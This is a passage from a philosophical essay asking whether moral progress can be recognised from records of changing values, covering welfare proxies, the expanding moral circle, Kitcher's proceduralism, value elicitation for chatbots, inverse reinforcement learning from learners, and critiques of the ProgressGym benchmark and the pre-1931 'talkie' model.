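The proxy can also fail in particular cases, as Evans admits. Race and gender equality improved in the United States over several decades while happiness, by some measures, stayed about the same. A government might raise welfare scores by forcing a happiness drug on everyone. Evans says we could mark that case as an exception, but we would need some other standard to recognize it as one. Psychologists began measuring people's sense of their own well-being in the 1950s, so no such surveys exist for the years around abolition. Evans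 intends the proxy mainly for comparing patterns across many populations, where it is more useful than for judging a single disputed change.

The choice between total and average happiness also matters. Suppose one more person is born who is only slightly happy, and nobody else is affected. Total happiness rises, but the average falls if everyone else is happier. Jamieson denies that such a case would be moral progress, on the grounds that we can't make the world morally better simply by breeding.

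### Who is inside the circle?

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) is the best-known account of moral inclusion. As Musschenga and Meynen summarize it, altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's community, and developed into a chosen ethic that covers more and more beings. Abolition fits this account well. The account needs a small adjustment to fit women's suffrage, because societies that denied women the vote rarely treated them as having no moral standing. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* suggests that women mostly came to count for more within the circle of moral concern, rather than entering it.

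Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, objects that this history includes the beings that entered the circle of moral concern but leaves out those that left it. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state and gave the gods treasure, slaves and food. Families made offerings to their ancestors, whereas few people today could name their great-grandparents. Medieval courts put rats and insects on trial and sometimes acquitted them. Modern writers call each widening progress and explain each narrowing by saying that nothing was really there to exclude, so Gwern concludes that the expanding-circle thesis assumes what it claims to find.

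The objection is weakest for the gods. If no gods exist, nobody suffered when the sacrifices stopped. C. S. Lewis similarly thought that ending the witch trials was an advance in knowledge, not in mercy. Buchanan and Powell also allow that *removing* sacred objects or rivers from the moral circle can be progress when honoring them places serious burdens on beings that do have interests.

But other examples of Gwern's don't depend on a mistake about what exists. Everyone agrees that the dead once lived and had wishes, yet courts refuse to enforce some of the trusts the dead meant to last forever. Whether this wrongs them is a moral question. People who agree on the biology of a fetus disagree about its moral standing, and laws on abortion and infanticide have moved in both directions since ancient times. Gwern also cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused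 in detention in 2008. That is strong evidence that Americans neglect prisoners, but weaker evidence of a narrowing circle, since earlier societies often flogged or tortured theirs.

Buchanan and Powell think that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one, but they accept that either mistake is possible, so they don't count including more beings as progress in itself. The standard becomes "include the beings that ought to be included". Nobody would reject that, but we can't apply it until we know which beings those are.

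### Benefits that people would recognize

Stuart Armstrong's remarks on slavery suggest a standard that seems to require less moral theory. He thinks the clearest cases of progress benefited people who had been badly treated, and that anyone who knew the facts would agree those people were better off. By contrast, he suspects that ideals of honor, or of closeness to extended family, have mostly changed without a clear direction, and that our ancestors could reasonably say we have declined by those ideals.

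It is easier to agree that freed people gained from abolition than that their gains should outweigh what slaveholders lost. Slaveholders knew they would lose labor and status, and better information would not have removed that loss. To call abolition progress, we have to say the loss didn't count or the gain mattered more. Nearly everyone today would readily say so, but that is a judgment about how to weigh gains against losses, and it doesn't follow from agreement about who gained.

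Judging progress by welfare, inclusion or informed benefit leads to different conclusions about farm animals. Suppose a country bans cages for laying hens, which makes eggs more expensive, and people become very slightly less satisfied with their lives.

- By Evans's proxy, the ban is not progress, because average human welfare has fallen. He could reply that happier people tend to be kinder, so that such bans may be more common in countries where welfare is rising. That is a claim about countries in general, and this ban could still be an exception.
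- By the inclusion standard, the ban is progress, provided that hens belong in the circle.
- Armstrong's standard gives no clear answer. An informed observer could see that the hens are better off, but he wrote about benefits to people, and a hen can't consider the facts and agree. We would first have to decide whether a hen's benefit counts.

Someone could hold any of these three views and be equally certain that abolition was progress.

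### Who chose the cases?

One could respond by adding the ban on hen cages to the agreed cases of progress. Buchanan and Powell already list better treatment of some animals as progress, and Jamieson's "index" of progress includes respect for animals and nature. If the ban is progress, Evans's proxy gives the wrong result for it. But then whoever draws up the list has favored one standard over another before testing any of them.

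Interracial marriage shows the same thing. Musschenga and Meynen describe Stan Godlovitch's proposal that morality progresses when more of our choices become matters of principle and fewer are simply permissible. Abolition fits this standard because people came to see owning others as wrong rather than permissible. But when Americans stopped thinking that interracial marriage was wrong, it became simply permissible, which looks like regress by the same standard. Buchanan and Powell call this change "proper demoralization", meaning that people rightly stopped condemning something harmless. Most readers will reject Godlovitch's standard before they stop approving of these marriages, and I think they are entitled to. But "rightly" expresses a moral judgment that did not come from survey data.

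Lists of agreed cases usually come from people with similar outlooks, writing for one another. Musschenga and Meynen say that judgments of moral progress normally address an audience that shares the evaluator's morality. Most Dutch people today would say the Netherlands has improved morally since the 16th century, but Musschenga and Meynen doubt that the 16th-century Dutch would agree. Jamieson's index also includes the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty and the extension of liberty. He expects many ethical theories to support it, but not the view that progress consists in the spread of Christianity or Buddhism, or in greater fidelity to the Quran or the Torah. He sees no way to defend the index fully without defending the theories behind it.

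People can agree that abolition was progress and still disagree about other changes. A devout Christian might think that slavery was wrong because God made all people in his image, and also that the acceptance of premarital sex was a decline. Buchanan and Powell count that acceptance as proper demoralization. A secular liberal's agreement about slavery gives the Christian no reason to reconsider premarital sex. Albersmeier warns that when people define moral progress differently, their agreement about cases may be a coincidence, and that appealing to intuition then leads to a standoff.

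Someone who denies that abolition was progress is harder to answer, because he rejects the method's starting premise. We can still correct his facts, point out inconsistencies in his views, and ask whether he has something to gain. Buchanan and Powell argue that people who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge its victims. They cite a letter in which a French noblewoman, an affectionate grandmother, approves of breaking a tax protester on the wheel and hanging others. But the same suspicion applies to people today who benefit from cheap meat or clothing, including those who draw up lists of moral progress.

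Buchanan and Powell therefore treat their own list as provisional. They suggest, for example, that abandoning the norm against unmarried women having children might not have been progress in unjust societies that give poor mothers little support. Withdrawing a verdict makes the identified set larger again. If people in the two-value example merely stopped calling the second step progress, every r between 0 and 2 would be possible. The next step would be regress by all the criteria this restores.

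## Can progress be recognised from how values changed?

A devout Christian and a secular liberal who disagree about premarital sex may still agree about how a society should change its values. Both might distrust a change in opinion if the government had jailed everyone who argued against it. They might have more confidence in a change that came after people had corrected factual errors and listened to those affected. Some philosophers have developed judgments like these into a theory called *proceduralism*, which holds that a change counts as progress because of how it came about, whatever values it led to.

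A procedural criterion evaluates changes in values rather than the values held at a given time, so it can produce results that no ranking of those values can. For example, both the adoption of Prohibition and its repeal can count as progress, provided that Americans debated openly each time and learned from what they heard.

### Learning from a change of mind

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought we could defend a change of values without first finding an ultimate standard of right and wrong. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, borrow his term "epistemic gain" for a change that corrects an error or omission in someone's earlier values, so that many people would say that person had learned something.

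Suppose a man prides himself on telling people exactly what he thinks. He notices that his friends have stopped confiding in him and realizes that he wanted honesty for the sake of trust, which his bluntness was destroying. He can defend his new, gentler honesty as a better version of what he already cared about. He only has to show that it improves on the old value, not that it is the best possible one.

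But people can tell such stories about moves in opposite directions. Suppose a woman leaves a strict church because she has come to think its rules hurt people, while her brother joins it because he thinks he has been living without regard for God. Each can say that their earlier values left something out. A complete record of what they valued and when would show both changes, but not which of them had learned something. Even if they agreed about whether the rules hurt people and whether God exists, they might still disagree about how much each should matter.

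### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Philip Kitcher's theory, *democratic contractualism*, is about conversations within a group. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes the ideal conversation. Everyone the matter could affect takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. Someone raises a situation from which they want relief. If the group agrees that it is urgent, members propose and try out responses until they find one that everyone affected would accept. A change is progress if it would survive however long people kept resolving problems this way.

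Real debates fall short of these conditions, so the record can't show directly what an ideal conversation would have concluded. A few centuries of data also can't show that a change would survive indefinitely. Kitcher thinks we can learn what the ideal conversation is like from changes we already regard as progress, such as those won by the abolitionist, feminist and LGBT movements. He recommends that we "focus only on the heroes" of that history.

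Studying only the successes could mislead us. Suppose historians find that eight out of ten changes that we agree were improvements followed a wide public debate. If eight out of ten changes that we agree were declines also followed one, debate wouldn't help us tell improvements from declines. We would have to study the declines too, and we would need moral premises to say which changes were improvements and which were declines.

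*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* discusses whether progress could consist entirely in following the right procedure, and adapts a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial is an *imperfect* procedure, because the defendant is either guilty or not, and the jury sometimes gets it wrong. Fair gambling is a *pure* procedure. If everyone bets freely and nobody cheats, any winnings are fair, because there is no separate standard for who should have won.

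If moral debate is like a trial, we need independent knowledge of what is better to find out how often debate reaches the right answer. If it is like fair gambling, as Kitcher's theory seems to imply, we don't need that knowledge, but we do need a reason to think that this procedure, rather than some other, makes its results morally better.

### When nobody complains

Kitcher's conversation starts with a complaint, but people who grew up under an unjust arrangement may not complain about it. Women in a patriarchal society may accept that certain kinds of life are not for them, and sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher therefore adds that societies should periodically review any limits on what some groups may aspire to, even when nobody objects.

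*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that this duty can't come from the conversation itself. Showing that women's acceptance comes from male authority isn't enough, because a belief with a bad origin might still survive a fair discussion. A pure proceduralist must either appeal to a standard outside the procedure or accept that a society does nothing wrong by failing to improve when nobody complains. The paper argues that there are compelling reasons for the second option, but many readers will find it hard to accept.

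Silence is also hard for a historian to interpret, because women who leave no petitions may be content or may have learned not to object.

A second objection concerns why the procedure matters. Kitcher traces ethics to early humans who lived in groups but had limited sympathy for one another, and who invented rules to reduce the resulting trouble. If his procedure matters only because it spares us that trouble, it serves our interests, but nobody has shown that its results are *morally* better. If it matters because concern for others is good in itself, then the case for the procedure relies on a moral standard from outside it.

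The paper still considers pure proceduralism possible. It suggests that people might create moral facts by taking part in a shared project, as they create facts about money and marriage. But slavery was a shared institution that also created facts about who owned whom, and those facts did not make it right.

### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also looks for progress in the way societies change. In her book *Progress and Regression*, she describes progress as a process in which a society learns from its crises and becomes better at solving problems, while regression systematically blocks that learning. She hopes to avoid ranking societies by their values, because European empires used such rankings to justify conquering people they called backward.

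Critics reply that calling one society better than another doesn't justify conquest, and that Jaeggi's theory ranks societies anyway, by how well they learn. They also deny that learning is what makes a change progress. Nazi officials used experience to solve problems in organizing mass murder. And a country that allows same-sex couples to marry may make progress by opening an existing institution to more people, without becoming better at solving problems. Jaeggi could answer that Nazi ideology blocked the kind of learning that matters. That seems right, but we can hardly say which kind matters without morally judging what the Nazis learned to do.

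These critics would rather identify progress directly. They think we don't need to study how child deaths fell to see that the fall is an improvement. Some skeptics object that we would have approved of slavery if we had been born earlier. The critics would answer this by asking those who have lived both with and without slavery, a test in the spirit of John Stuart Mill. They say they know of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back.

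France is at least a partial counterexample, since it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. One could reply that Napoleon's government made that decision, and that the people it enslaved again would have chosen differently. But then the test depends on whose preferences count, and giving the enslaved a say already requires a moral position. Critics who call abolition progress without relying on the test at least state their moral premises openly.

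### What a record can show about a procedure

A historical record can show that a parliament debated a law for years, or that the police closed the newspapers that opposed it, but it can't show that debate improves values or that censorship makes them worse. Someone who thinks that crowds are easily led astray, and that wise guardians should protect inherited values, can accept all of these facts and still conclude that debate makes values worse and censorship improves them.

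Procedural criteria leave fewer possibilities to choose between. If we ignore matters of degree, a real conversation either meets or fails each of Kitcher's three conditions, so there are eight kinds of conversation. A purely procedural rule classifies the changes produced by each kind as progress or not, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules rather than infinitely many. The record fits all of them until we add a moral premise. If people could agree on one verdict for each kind of conversation, only one rule would remain, and it would also cover every later change.

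People who disagree about divorce or hen cages may therefore benefit from discussing procedures for settling such questions. They may agree more easily on a procedure than on the answers, and they can test a single procedure against many cases they already agree on.

A procedural theory can also fail that test. Suppose Americans adopted and repealed Prohibition after the same kind of conversation. Anyone who regards only the repeal as progress would then have to reject all 256 rules. A defender might reply that the conversations differed, because women in most states lacked equal voting rights when the states ratified Prohibition in 1919. That may be fair, but a fourth yes-or-no condition raises the number of rules from 256 to 65,536, and someone who keeps adding conditions to explain away awkward cases will eventually be able to fit almost any set of judgements.

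### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to apply Taylor's idea. They wanted to find values for a chatbot to follow, so they asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how it should answer one of three questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion and another from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 had used.

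GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, interviewed the participants about what they paid attention to when making such choices, and summarized each person's answers on a "values card". It then looked for pairs of cards in which the second value might improve on the first, and wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from the first to the second. In one story, someone who wanted to instill discipline realizes that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a stronger motive for it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

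Wherever a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A value ranks higher when more arrows point to it, especially if those arrows come from values that also rank high.

This method sometimes favored people with relevant experience. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people gave judgments, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

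The researchers also showed participants their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers give the same figure as the share who endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a stronger claim, since a person can think a vote was fair without thinking the winner was right.

The arrows formed only one small loop, so nearly all the judgments could fit on a single scale from less wise to wiser. The scale would be just as consistent if it were reversed, so its direction comes from the participants' judgments about who had become wiser.

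It also comes partly from GPT-4, which chose the moves participants would consider and was told to make them look like gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could have affected the results. Researchers could check this by writing equally persuasive stories about the opposite move, from curiosity to discipline, and showing them to a second sample. If most readers approved of those moves too, they would be responding more to the storytelling than to the values.

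The format of the cards also excluded some moral claims before anyone voted. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder, which the researchers' scoring rated as highly ideological. After a long interview, GPT-4 gave her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She said she could not want this for people of other faiths, because she believed their religions were false, and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. Klingefjord and colleagues think the interview uncovered the personal value behind an ideological statement. But she may have meant literally that abortion is murder, and the card leaves that claim out.

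### Admitting only improvements

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, one proposal by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) is to accept a value or norm only if it is a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" over another. They want AI systems, and the institutions that shape them, to serve what people value, and they think lists of preferences are a poor guide to this. A list can show that a society used to prefer slavery and now prefers freedom, but it gives no reason to regard the change as more than a shift in taste.

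They describe several ways to demonstrate an improvement. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, as Taylor suggested. It might also reconcile two values that conflict, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, respect for the person we are talking to can explain when honesty should come before tact. A new norm might also help a group reach better outcomes more reliably.

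Edelman and colleagues hope to recognise progress without imposing a moral theory, by asking what counts as an improvement from the point of view of the person or community concerned. But people can interpret respect so that honesty nearly always outweighs tact, or the reverse. The siblings who swapped positions on the church both believe they corrected an omission. A norm that benefits everyone by their own standards is easy to call an improvement in outcomes, but slaveholders lost by abolition.

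Judgments that one value improves on another can count as evidence if we assume such judgments are right more often than not. Suppose 101 people independently judge whether curiosity is a wiser value than discipline. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

As with optimism and pessimism about history, we can't tell from the votes alone which situation we are in. Most of us would assume that people are usually right. I think this is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption. We could support it by first testing whether the judges recognise moves we already agree are improvements, such as from accepting slavery to rejecting it, but someone who gets the easy cases right may still do badly on the hard ones. And if all 101 people read the same persuasive story,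 their judgments are not independent, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What we would want if we knew more

We might ask where people's values would end up after ideal reflection, instead of asking them to judge changes that have already happened. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something similar for advanced AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people [they] wished" to be, and had grown up farther together. It would then look for the desires on which these predictions converge. If we used this idea to define progress, a society would improve when its values moved closer to the ones it would reach through such reflection.

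Klingefjord and colleagues object that such an AI would treat people as black boxes, and that people could not easily check what it was trying to achieve. They prefer that people state their values explicitly, so that anyone can inspect them.

Critics of idealization raise the more basic difficulty that there are many ways to idealize a person, and these may lead to different values. One version of you might spend ten years in a monastery and another ten years working in a refugee camp. Each would learn things the other didn't. Even if each then went through the other's ten years, they might still disagree, because what people learn first can affect how they interpret what they learn later. And even if they knew all the facts, they couldn't derive from them how to weigh loyalty against fairness, for the reason Hume gave.

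We could let people choose how they want to be idealized, but many are unsure, and they might choose badly. To work out what they would choose after ideal reflection, we would first need to know what ideal reflection is. People's approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough, because a sect's training may convince its members that it is the best way to find the truth.

Some critics also ask why the desires of an idealized self should have any authority. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, a better-informed person may be more likely to find it, but without such a truth it is harder to say what that person gets right.

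This difficulty would matter less if different ways of reflecting gave the same answer. If every reasonable way led people to condemn slavery, we could call abolition progress without choosing between them, even if they gave different answers about hen cages. We would still have to decide which ways are reasonable. Nearly everyone would exclude the sect's training, but anyone who excludes it because of the values it produces is judging it by its results.

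## What do machines that learn from a record of change assume?

A computer program can learn what someone wants by observing how that person changes, provided its designers are right to assume that the changes are improvements. Several methods do this well with games and simulated robots. One project has also tried to teach AI systems about moral progress from nine centuries of text, but nobody can check the assumption there as they can in games and simulations.

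### Watching someone learn

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) describe a Japanese woman learning a traditional board game from her grandfather while a French friend watches. The friend doesn't know the rules or speak Japanese, but he can see how her play changes as she gets better. The researchers ask whether he could work out the aim of the game and eventually play it better than she does.

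Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that he needs some assumption about how her wants lead to her actions, and Jacq and colleagues assume a rule for how the learner improves. The learner estimates how much total reward each action would bring if it otherwise went on behaving as before, and then shifts toward the more rewarding actions. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, the learner's new probability of choosing a is

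π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α sets how much randomness the learner keeps. (In the full version, Q also includes a bonus for varied behavior.)

An observer can run this calculation backward. Suppose α is 1 and the learner faces a single choice between left and right. If it goes left 73% of the time after the improvement, left must be worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, more than right. When actions have later consequences, the observer also needs to know how the learner behaved before the improvement, where each action leads and how much the learner discounts the future. With all this information, a single improvement reveals the reward function r up to changes of the form

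r(s, a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, E is the average over possible next situations and f is any function. These changes are harmless. They pay the learner f(s) in each situation and charge it the discounted f(s′) for the next one, so over a long journey everything cancels except the payment at the starting point. The best course of action stays the same.

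In one test, the learner moved around a small grid with rewards and penalties. It scored −19.7 when it moved at random and 0.72 after one improvement. An observer who knew exactly how the learner behaved before and after that improvement recovered the rewards from this single change and then scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

Observers that saw only 1,000 sampled moves per improvement did less well, but most still beat the learner, even when the learner didn't follow the assumed rule. For example, when the learner's behavior moved in random steps from aimless toward optimal, the observer averaged 3.95 and the learner 1.76. The exception was a learner that used Q-learning, a standard training method, and averaged 3.99 to its observer's 3.65. That difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

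Jacq and colleagues also used four simulated robots. On a scale where the learner's first observed performance is 0 and its last is 1, the observers scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots. On the fourth, Hopper, the observer scored −0.99, far below where the learner had started. Hopper often fell over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer came to treat lying on the ground as rewarding.

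Later methods vary the assumed rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for a reward function that explains each update to the learner's behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learning rate, which sets the size of the learner's updates, is small and known to the observer.

How much we can infer about a learner's preferences depends on what we assume about how it learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* first considers a learner whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero. We can infer which action is best for this learner, but not how much better it is than the others, because a learner that always does the same thing may be indifferent between all its options. A second kind of learner always chooses with some randomness, favors the options it currently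 thinks are better, and has estimates of their value that approach the truth. If we know how random its choices are, we can infer how strongly it prefers each option to the others from how often it chooses each one.

### Ranking attempts by date

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, make do with a much simpler assumption. Their method, T-REX, starts from a list of attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each moment so that better attempts receive higher totals. If it gives two attempts the totals J₁ and J₂, the method takes the probability that the second attempt is better to be

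exp(J₂) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)).

Training adjusts the network to make the given rankings as probable as possible. Another program then learns the task using the network's outputs as rewards.

Rankings are more informative than behavior alone. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, as in the "aimless" explanation of Alice's poker, but it scores every attempt equally, so it doesn't fit a ranking that places one attempt above another.

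Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using attempts by partly trained programs. It beat the best of these attempts in seven. In Breakout, for example, the best attempt scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored 0 and the best attempt scored 13,235.

The rankings in those tests came from the games' real scores. With simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the attempts by date alone, assuming that later attempts were better. This worked about as well as using the real scores on most of the tests. A list of attempts in date order is the closest thing in this research to a record of changing values, because it shows when each attempt was made without rating it.

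The assumption was safe for these robots because the program controlling them was training on the real reward, so its later attempts were usually better. T-REX can tolerate some exceptions, and on one robot task it still worked well when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. A successor, *TROFI* (2025), also needs someone to rank some of the attempts.

### When the learner gets worse

Suppose that a man plays a video game all evening while getting steadily drunker, and we use T-REX to rank his attempts by date. The network will learn to reward whatever became more common as the evening went on, such as crashing. If we reverse the order of two attempts and also reverse the sign of every reward, the formula gives

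exp(−J₁) / (exp(−J₁) + exp(−J₂)) = exp(J₂) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)).

This is the probability we started with, so the opposite rewards fit the reversed ranking exactly as well as the original rewards fit the correct one. We could not detect the mistake from the quality of the fit.

The method of Jacq and colleagues can go wrong in the same way. Suppose left really is worth 1 unit more than right, but the learner follows the assumed rule with the sign of Q reversed. It will then go left only 27% of the time, and the observer will conclude that right is worth 1 unit more. (Playing a record of improvement backward has a different effect. If the learner goes from choosing left 73% of the time to choosing it 50% of the time, the observer will conclude that it is indifferent, because in a single choice the formula depends only on where the learner ends up.)

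With a game, we would soon discover the error by looking at the score, but a historian who assumes that later values are better has no such check. Even from a correct inference, we would learn only what the society was pursuing, which need not be moral, since a society can get steadily better at conquest.

### Nine centuries of language models

Qiu and colleagues worry that AI systems trained on today's values will reinforce them, including moral errors nobody has noticed yet. They built ProgressGym so that researchers could develop systems that learn from how values have changed. It uses 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they trained one language model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and they use these 18 models to represent the people of the past.

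Each model answers thousands of moral questions, and its answers become scores on 19 dimensions. Ten concern moral rules, such as not deceiving people. Five are "moral foundations", such as care and loyalty, and four are worldviews, including a traditional and a modern one.

ProgressGym sets three tasks for an AI model that learns from these stand-ins, one century at a time:

- In PG-Follow, it has to match the values of the current century.
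- In PG-Predict, it gets credit for being close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, it also influences the simulated people, who learn from its answers as well as from the next century's model. The score depends on how close those people come to the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of algorithm. Lifelong algorithms retrain the AI model on each century's preferences as they arrive. Extrapolative algorithms predict later preferences and train the model on the prediction. The simpler extrapolative version draws a straight line through the last two centuries and extends it by one century. Suppose the 16th-century model prefers the first of two answers, recorded as −1, and the 17th-century model prefers the second, recorded as +1. The line then reaches +3 in the 18th century, so the program trains on three copies of the preference for the second answer.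 The more complex version fits a curve through three centuries and extends it by two.

The table gives the best score of each algorithm with any of the training methods they tried:

| Algorithm | PG-Follow (maximum 8) | PG-Predict (maximum 45) | PG-Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| Extrapolative, straight line | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolative, curve | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

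The lifelong algorithm makes no predictions, yet it got the highest score on PG-Predict. But the differences are small, and the training method often mattered more than the algorithm. Some combinations of the two damaged the AI model so badly that it could no longer answer the questions. Qiu and colleagues ran these tests only with the smaller models, and they call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

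The scores are also less impressive than they look, because they are sums of cosine similarities. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers, and equals 1 when the proportions are identical. Suppose one society scores 0.6 on care and 0.4 on loyalty, while another scores 0.4 on care and 0.6 on loyalty. They have opposite priorities, but their cosine similarity is 0.92. The best PG-Follow score averages 0.88 per century. We would need the score of an AI model that never changed to interpret that average, and the published results don't include one.

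### How well do the models represent the past?

All 18 stand-ins started as versions of Llama 3, a modern language model made by Meta, so they had already been trained on a great deal of modern writing before they received extra training on text from their own century. The 13th-century model's answer to a question about God and the king began much like an encyclopedia entry and mentioned what people believe "in many monarchies". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' ability to reflect historical values is limited.

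They also found that scores on the moral foundations were very similar across the centuries and suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been stable. That may be right, but the scores could also be similar because the models share an origin.

The texts are almost entirely in English, and legal documents make up more than two-thirds of their total length. The mix of sources also changes over time, which can look like a change in values. If a library holds mostly sermons from one century and mostly court records from the next, religion will seem to decline even if nobody's faith has changed. In a separate analysis of the texts, religion peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th. Qiu and colleagues connect this with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. They are probably at least partly right, but the changing mix of sources may also have contributed. They recommend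 reweighting the sources in future work.

Even with perfect texts, extrapolation would have a further limitation. It can strengthen or weaken preferences that people already have, but Qiu and colleagues point out that much moral progress seems to come from new concepts. Extrapolating from medieval opinions about kings and bishops, for example, would not produce the idea that a patient must consent to surgery.

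### Why later centuries score higher

The formula for PG-Predict, which Qiu and colleagues describe as a "Measure of Progress", is

U = Σₙ Σₘ max₍k≥m₎ sim(k, n),

where sim(k, n) is the similarity between the values of century k and those of the AI model at step n. For each century m, the formula finds the model's best match among that century and all later ones, and then adds up these best matches. The last century is a candidate every time, while the first is a candidate only once.

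A shortened version with three centuries shows the effect. Suppose the similarity is 1 between a century and itself, 0.8 between neighbors on this short list, and 0.6 between the two ends. An AI model that matches the 13th century perfectly gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, and one that matches the 21st gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If we run the same formula on the centuries in reverse order, these two scores change places:

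| AI model matches | Score in the usual order | Score in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 13th century | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 17th century | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 21st century | 3.0 | 2.4 |

When similarity falls steadily with distance in time, as in this example, the formula ranks each century above the one before it. Nine centuries have eight steps between them, and each step can be labelled as progress or not, which gives 256 possible combinations. The formula's ranking matches the one in which all eight steps are progress. It would rank the centuries the same way if values had drifted at random, since a random walk also tends to get closer to its own endpoint.

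Yet Qiu and colleagues write that their approach is "strictly value-neutral", and "without a priori assumptions on the direction of moral progress". This is true in the sense that the formula doesn't mention liberty, piety or any other value, and would reward a move toward theocracy just as readily if history had gone that way. But it makes the normative assumption that progress runs from earlier to later. They also write that quantitative studies, including international surveys of values, have shown a trend toward "ideal morality". Surveys can show a trend in values, but they can't show that it leads toward ideal morality.

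The questionnaire contains another evaluative term, "progressively-inclined." Qiu and colleagues calculate the scores by adding up the probabilities that a model will choose the answers they label this way, but their definition doesn't explain what makes an answer progressive. Their sample question on loyalty asks whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself. Many people who call themselves progressive would disagree and many traditionalists would agree, but neither group could tell from the label which answer counts.

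This label probably matters less than the formula. If we swapped the labels on every question about loyalty, some similarities would change, but an AI model that exactly matched a century would still have a similarity of 1 with it. Later centuries would also still be candidates more often, so the formula is what favors the present over the past.

### What the benchmark does measure

ProgressGym tests how well an AI system tracks and predicts simulated changes in values. This is useful whether or not the changes are improvements, since even someone who thinks modern values are terrible may want to know how opinion will change. Admirers and critics of the modern world both have reason to worry about AI systems that stop people's values from changing, and PG-Coevolve is an early attempt to study that risk.

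Calling the score a measure of progress causes trouble mainly when we use it to choose between AI systems. Qiu and colleagues want to guard against the moral errors of our own time, but their benchmark's data end in the 21st century, so an AI model that avoided one of those errors could score lower than a model that repeated it. No benchmark can use data from the future, so the best we can do is test methods on past changes and hope they generalize.

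### Models that have read only old texts

A model that has never seen modern writing would be a better stand-in for people of the past than an adapted version of Llama 3. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on texts from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the training data contained 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The model's output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

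This makes a fairer test of prediction possible, because talkie's training data contains little about how values changed after 1930. Researchers could ask it to predict how opinion on divorce or interracial marriage would develop over the next ninety years, then compare its predictions with Gallup's figures.

Talkie isn't perfectly separated from the present. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie's makers found signs of "temporal leakage", including an anachronistic answer about Franklin D. Roosevelt. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, another language model judged talkie's answers during the last stage of its training. If that judge was a modern model, talkie may have picked up some of its preferences. Talkie also doesn't represent the values of 1930 in particular. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage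 LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the latest date in the collection, so older attitudes are mixed in.

Levine and colleagues ask how surprising historical events from different decades are to talkie. Researchers could do the same with moral opinions, and many of today's would probably be surprising to it. But people in 1930 would have been surprised by either a great moral discovery or a great moral collapse, so surprise alone can't show which one happened. If we asked talkie, its answer would have to come from the moral standards in its training texts, just as a modern model's would come from ours.

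### Changed minds and careless answers

All these methods treat a change in someone's answers as a change in their values, but people also give different answers because they are tired or distracted. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people's moral choices change over a short period. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients who needed a kidney and asked which patient should get the only one available. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting and whether they had committed violent crimes.

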